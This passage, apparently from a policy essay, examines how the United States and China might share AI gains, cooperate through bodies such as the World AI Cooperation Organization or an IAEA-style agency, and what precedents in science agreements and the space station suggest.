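With no payment, or a payment of 20, A does better by racing whatever B does. With a payment of 40, A does better by holding back whatever B does. Holding back becomes the better choice once the payment exceeds a third of the prize, because the extra chance of winning is then worth less than the cost of racing. This result is stronger than in the stag hunt, where a country holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. A still has to trust B to pay, but it no longer has to trust B to hold back.

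The payment falls due when the winner is strongest and the loser is least able to insist on it. If each country doubted that the winner would pay, the promised 40 would be worth less in advance. In this example, both would go back to racing unless they thought payment was at least 83 per cent likely. Even if the winner promised to split the gains equally, they would need to think payment at least 67 per cent likely.

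Companies can promise to share the gains from AI more credibly than governments can. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a contract in which an AI developer commits to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A court could enforce the contract against a company, but no court could make the United States or China hand over a large part of its income.

The two countries could reduce the problem by exchanging assets before either wins the race. For example, each government could hold shares in the other country's leading AI companies and receive annual dividends. But US Treasury rules in force since January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and a US government committee can stop Chinese investors from buying into American companies. The winner could also confiscate the other country's shares.

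Money would not compensate for every loss either. If the loser also feared domination and counted that danger as a loss of 50, the winner would have to give it more than 58 to remove its motive to race. The winner would then keep less than it gave away, which no government would accept. Benefit-sharing works best if countries want AI for economic growth, as many analysts believe China mainly does, and worst if they believe superintelligence will decide who rules.

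The United States is unlikely to share the proceeds of AI, its most valuable industry, judging by its refusal to share those of deep-sea mining when that industry scarcely existed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treated minerals on the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies would have had to share revenue and transfer technology to an international enterprise that mined on behalf of all countries. Ronald Reagan refused to sign, largely because of these terms. Negotiators dropped the compulsory transfers in 1994, but the Senate has still not approved the convention, which China has joined. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law instead.

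A smaller exchange could be self-enforcing. Each country might let the other's medical researchers use its best models for biology at the price its own researchers pay. If one country cut off access, the other would notice within a day and could do the same. This would work only while each country had something the other wanted, and the 2026 dispute over access to Anthropic's models suggests that even an exchange this small would be difficult.

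### From Xi's initiative to a world AI organisation

Common governance has advanced further than joint building or benefit-sharing, though without the United States. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called for human control of AI, testing according to the level of risk, and UN discussions on an international institution to govern the technology. Under it, all countries would have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. The initiative also opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, an obvious reference to American technology controls.

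In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan in Shanghai. The plan covered computing infrastructure, open-source software, common standards, energy use and sharing information about threats, and supported the UN's work on AI. Li also proposed a new organisation to promote cooperation.

Governments signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It began with 29 signatories and had 38 by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of them, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Vietnam and Iran. It classes only Belarus, Serbia and Georgia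 as European. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's land and people, but China accounts for well over a third of those people, and most members have little advanced AI.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI and gives it the job of matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, coordinating national rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. A Council of all members decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if every effort at consensus fails. Members pay according to a scale adapted from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave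 with a year's notice.

None of the listed functions gives WAICO the power to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. The international law website Völkerrechtsblog had published a proposal for a much stronger WAICO that would monitor compliance with safety standards as well as help to transfer technology. The governments that signed in Shanghai agreed to help with technology transfer but not to the monitoring. Magliveras thinks the organisation could still produce binding principles without a new treaty, but members that joined for training and cheap models have little reason to want strict ones.

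According to Xinhua, China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first member to ratify it and that preparations for the organisation were continuing. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO could open quickly but, as Magliveras warns, with very few full members.

### Equal rights and picking sides

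Chinese officials argue that countries which missed earlier industrial revolutions should not need permission to take part in this one. In July, China told a UN meeting on cyber security that all countries may "independently choose their paths" in digital technology, ChinaTechNews reported. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended WAICO's launch, called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

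The argument suits China, which wants customers for its models and allies against chip controls. It is also fair, because Kenya and Cambodia will live with the effects of AI but have no frontier laboratory and no say in the AI Dialogue. But an equal right to develop AI does not include any safety requirements. If it included a right to develop superintelligence, it would conflict with any limit that Washington and Beijing agreed between themselves.

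American critics worry that China will gain influence through its diplomacy on AI, which *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) presents as a danger to America's position. A country that adopts Chinese standards and trains its officials in Shanghai may go on to buy Chinese models and data centres. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure, and leaves open whether members will shape WAICO's standards or adopt Chinese ones. American companies that sell models abroad would also gain from standards that suited them.

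The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI in principle. On 25 June, at a Washington summit of the Pax Silica group of partner countries, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty" as the alternative, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He meant that countries should contribute to new technology through partnerships among market economies rather than try to own every part of it. Thirty-five countries signed an accompanying statement on AI's opportunities.

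By August the State Department had drafted a letter telling those 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that each country has the right to choose its partners. Kazakhstan, a possible source of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to a Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

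A month later Washington agreed to its own regular talks on AI with Beijing, which makes it harder to tell Kazakhstan that it can't deal with both. The two positions are consistent if the administration objects only to bodies it doesn't lead. In that case, a common institution would have to be very modest. WAICO's Council can admit any state as an observer, and sending an American official to observe wouldn't commit Washington to anything. China could in turn ask to observe technical meetings of the Western safety institutes.

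American and Chinese engineers already work together in SC 42, a committee of the international standards organisations. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), the student Charlie Andrade suggests using it to agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities. He points to civil aviation, where technicians agreed on measurements before governments agreed on how to act on them. Companies can ignore a standard, so this would not restrain anyone by itself, but a later, legally binding agreement would need the same measurements.

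### An atomic agency for AI

The usual model for a stronger body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries founded in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine and power, and inspects them to check that they don't divert material to weapons. Belfield proposes a similar International AI Agency, which would give countries access to research and benefits, develop safeguards, and check that countries complied with them. Under a linked treaty, only countries the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

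He argues that AI chips could be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. That gives the countries where those companies are based a strong inducement to offer. This inducement would work better on a country with no chip industry than on China, which is building its own.

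A deeper flaw in the comparison with the IAEA is that the agency's inspections mainly constrain countries without nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, China and the three other recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the same five countries have vetoes. An AI agency on this model could stop a country like Brazil from building superintelligence, but not the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build it. To end their race, the agency would first have to inspect both of them, and the IAEA has never inspected the weapons programmes of its strongest members.

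Nuclear history also supports American worries about technology transfer. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes in the 1950s, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. Peaceful and military uses are even harder to separate in AI, so an agency that shared advanced models or chips in return for promises of peaceful use would run the same risk. It could instead give poorer countries supervised access to models over the internet and keep the ability to cut that access off. Those countries might object that this would leave them as dependent as before.

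Belfield's agency would grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes, which he described in 2024 as including Britain, the United States, Japan and several other rich democracies but not China. China has started an organisation without the United States. Each government can find a reason to stay out of the other's body, so a shared agency would probably have to start afresh at the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China is open to international oversight within the UN, while the United States opposes global controls. China has not had to give up much for this position so far, because no UN body has asked to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

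### American and Chinese scientists since 1979

The two countries have tested smaller forms of cooperation for almost half a century. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979, weeks after their governments established diplomatic relations. The agreement gave government agencies a legal basis for joint work and set terms for sharing the results. In a study in the 1990s, American and Chinese health researchers followed nearly 250,000 pregnancies and found that folic acid tablets greatly reduced serious birth defects of the brain and spine. Both countries benefited, and neither had a reason to keep the finding secret.

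In 2009 Barack Obama and Hu Jintao set up a joint Clean Energy Research Center with a planned $150 million over five years, half from the United States and half from China. Each country paid its own researchers, who worked mostly in their own laboratories under a shared plan and agreed rules on patents. This was closer to parallel work than to a shared laboratory like CERN, and it avoided most arguments over who controlled what.

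By 2023 many members of Congress saw the 1979 U.S.-China science and technology agreement as a route for Chinese technology theft. The Biden administration extended it for six months at a time and then let it lapse in August 2024. That December the two governments renewed it for five years in a much narrower form. It now covers only basic research between government agencies, has stronger terms on researchers' safety and access to data, and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which Washington defines to include AI. The renewal is evidence that cooperation can survive great mistrust, but the governments saved the agreement by excluding the field that a joint AI project would need it to cover. University scientists can still collaborate, since most of their work never depended on the agreement.

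Congress has restricted cooperation more tightly in space. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with China unless a law permits it or NASA certifies that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. NASA must consult the FBI and tell Congress in advance. Some contact has continued. In 2019 the two space agencies exchanged data about a Chinese landing on the far side of the Moon, and in 2025 China lent Moon samples to researchers at two American universities.

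The amendment may have prevented some theft, though nobody can measure how much. It didn't stop China from completing its own space station in 2022. It also applies to the White House science office, which Kratsios leads, but not to the Treasury, which runs the American side of the AI Dialogue. Congress could extend the ban to a joint AI laboratory with one sentence in a spending bill, so the laboratory would need supporters in both Congress and the White House.

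### The space station

The United States and Russia kept cooperating on the International Space Station even as their relations worsened. Washington invited Russia to help build it in 1993, both to gain from Russian experience and to give Russian rocket engineers work so that they wouldn't sell their skills to countries seeking missiles. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most other contacts with the Russian government but kept the station going. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That July, with relations at their worst in decades, the two space agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members to the station.

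The US-Russian partnership on the International Space Station lasted because neither country could easily run the station alone. Russian engines kept it in orbit, while the American side supplied most of the electricity. From 2011 to 2020, only Russian spacecraft could take astronauts there. A government that walked out would have lost its investment and endangered its own people. The station also mattered little to the war in Ukraine, so neither side gave the other a decisive weapon by staying.

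A joint AI project could recreate some of the space station partners' dependence on each other. Each country could hold half of the key to the model's weights, for example, or supply chips that the other's software needed. But either side could escape the dependence by copying the model, and would have the strongest reason to do so just as the model became powerful. The space station is therefore a better guide for a shared medical model or a testing laboratory than for superintelligence. Its partners also agreed to it when Russia was weak and wanted to join the West, neither of which is true of China.
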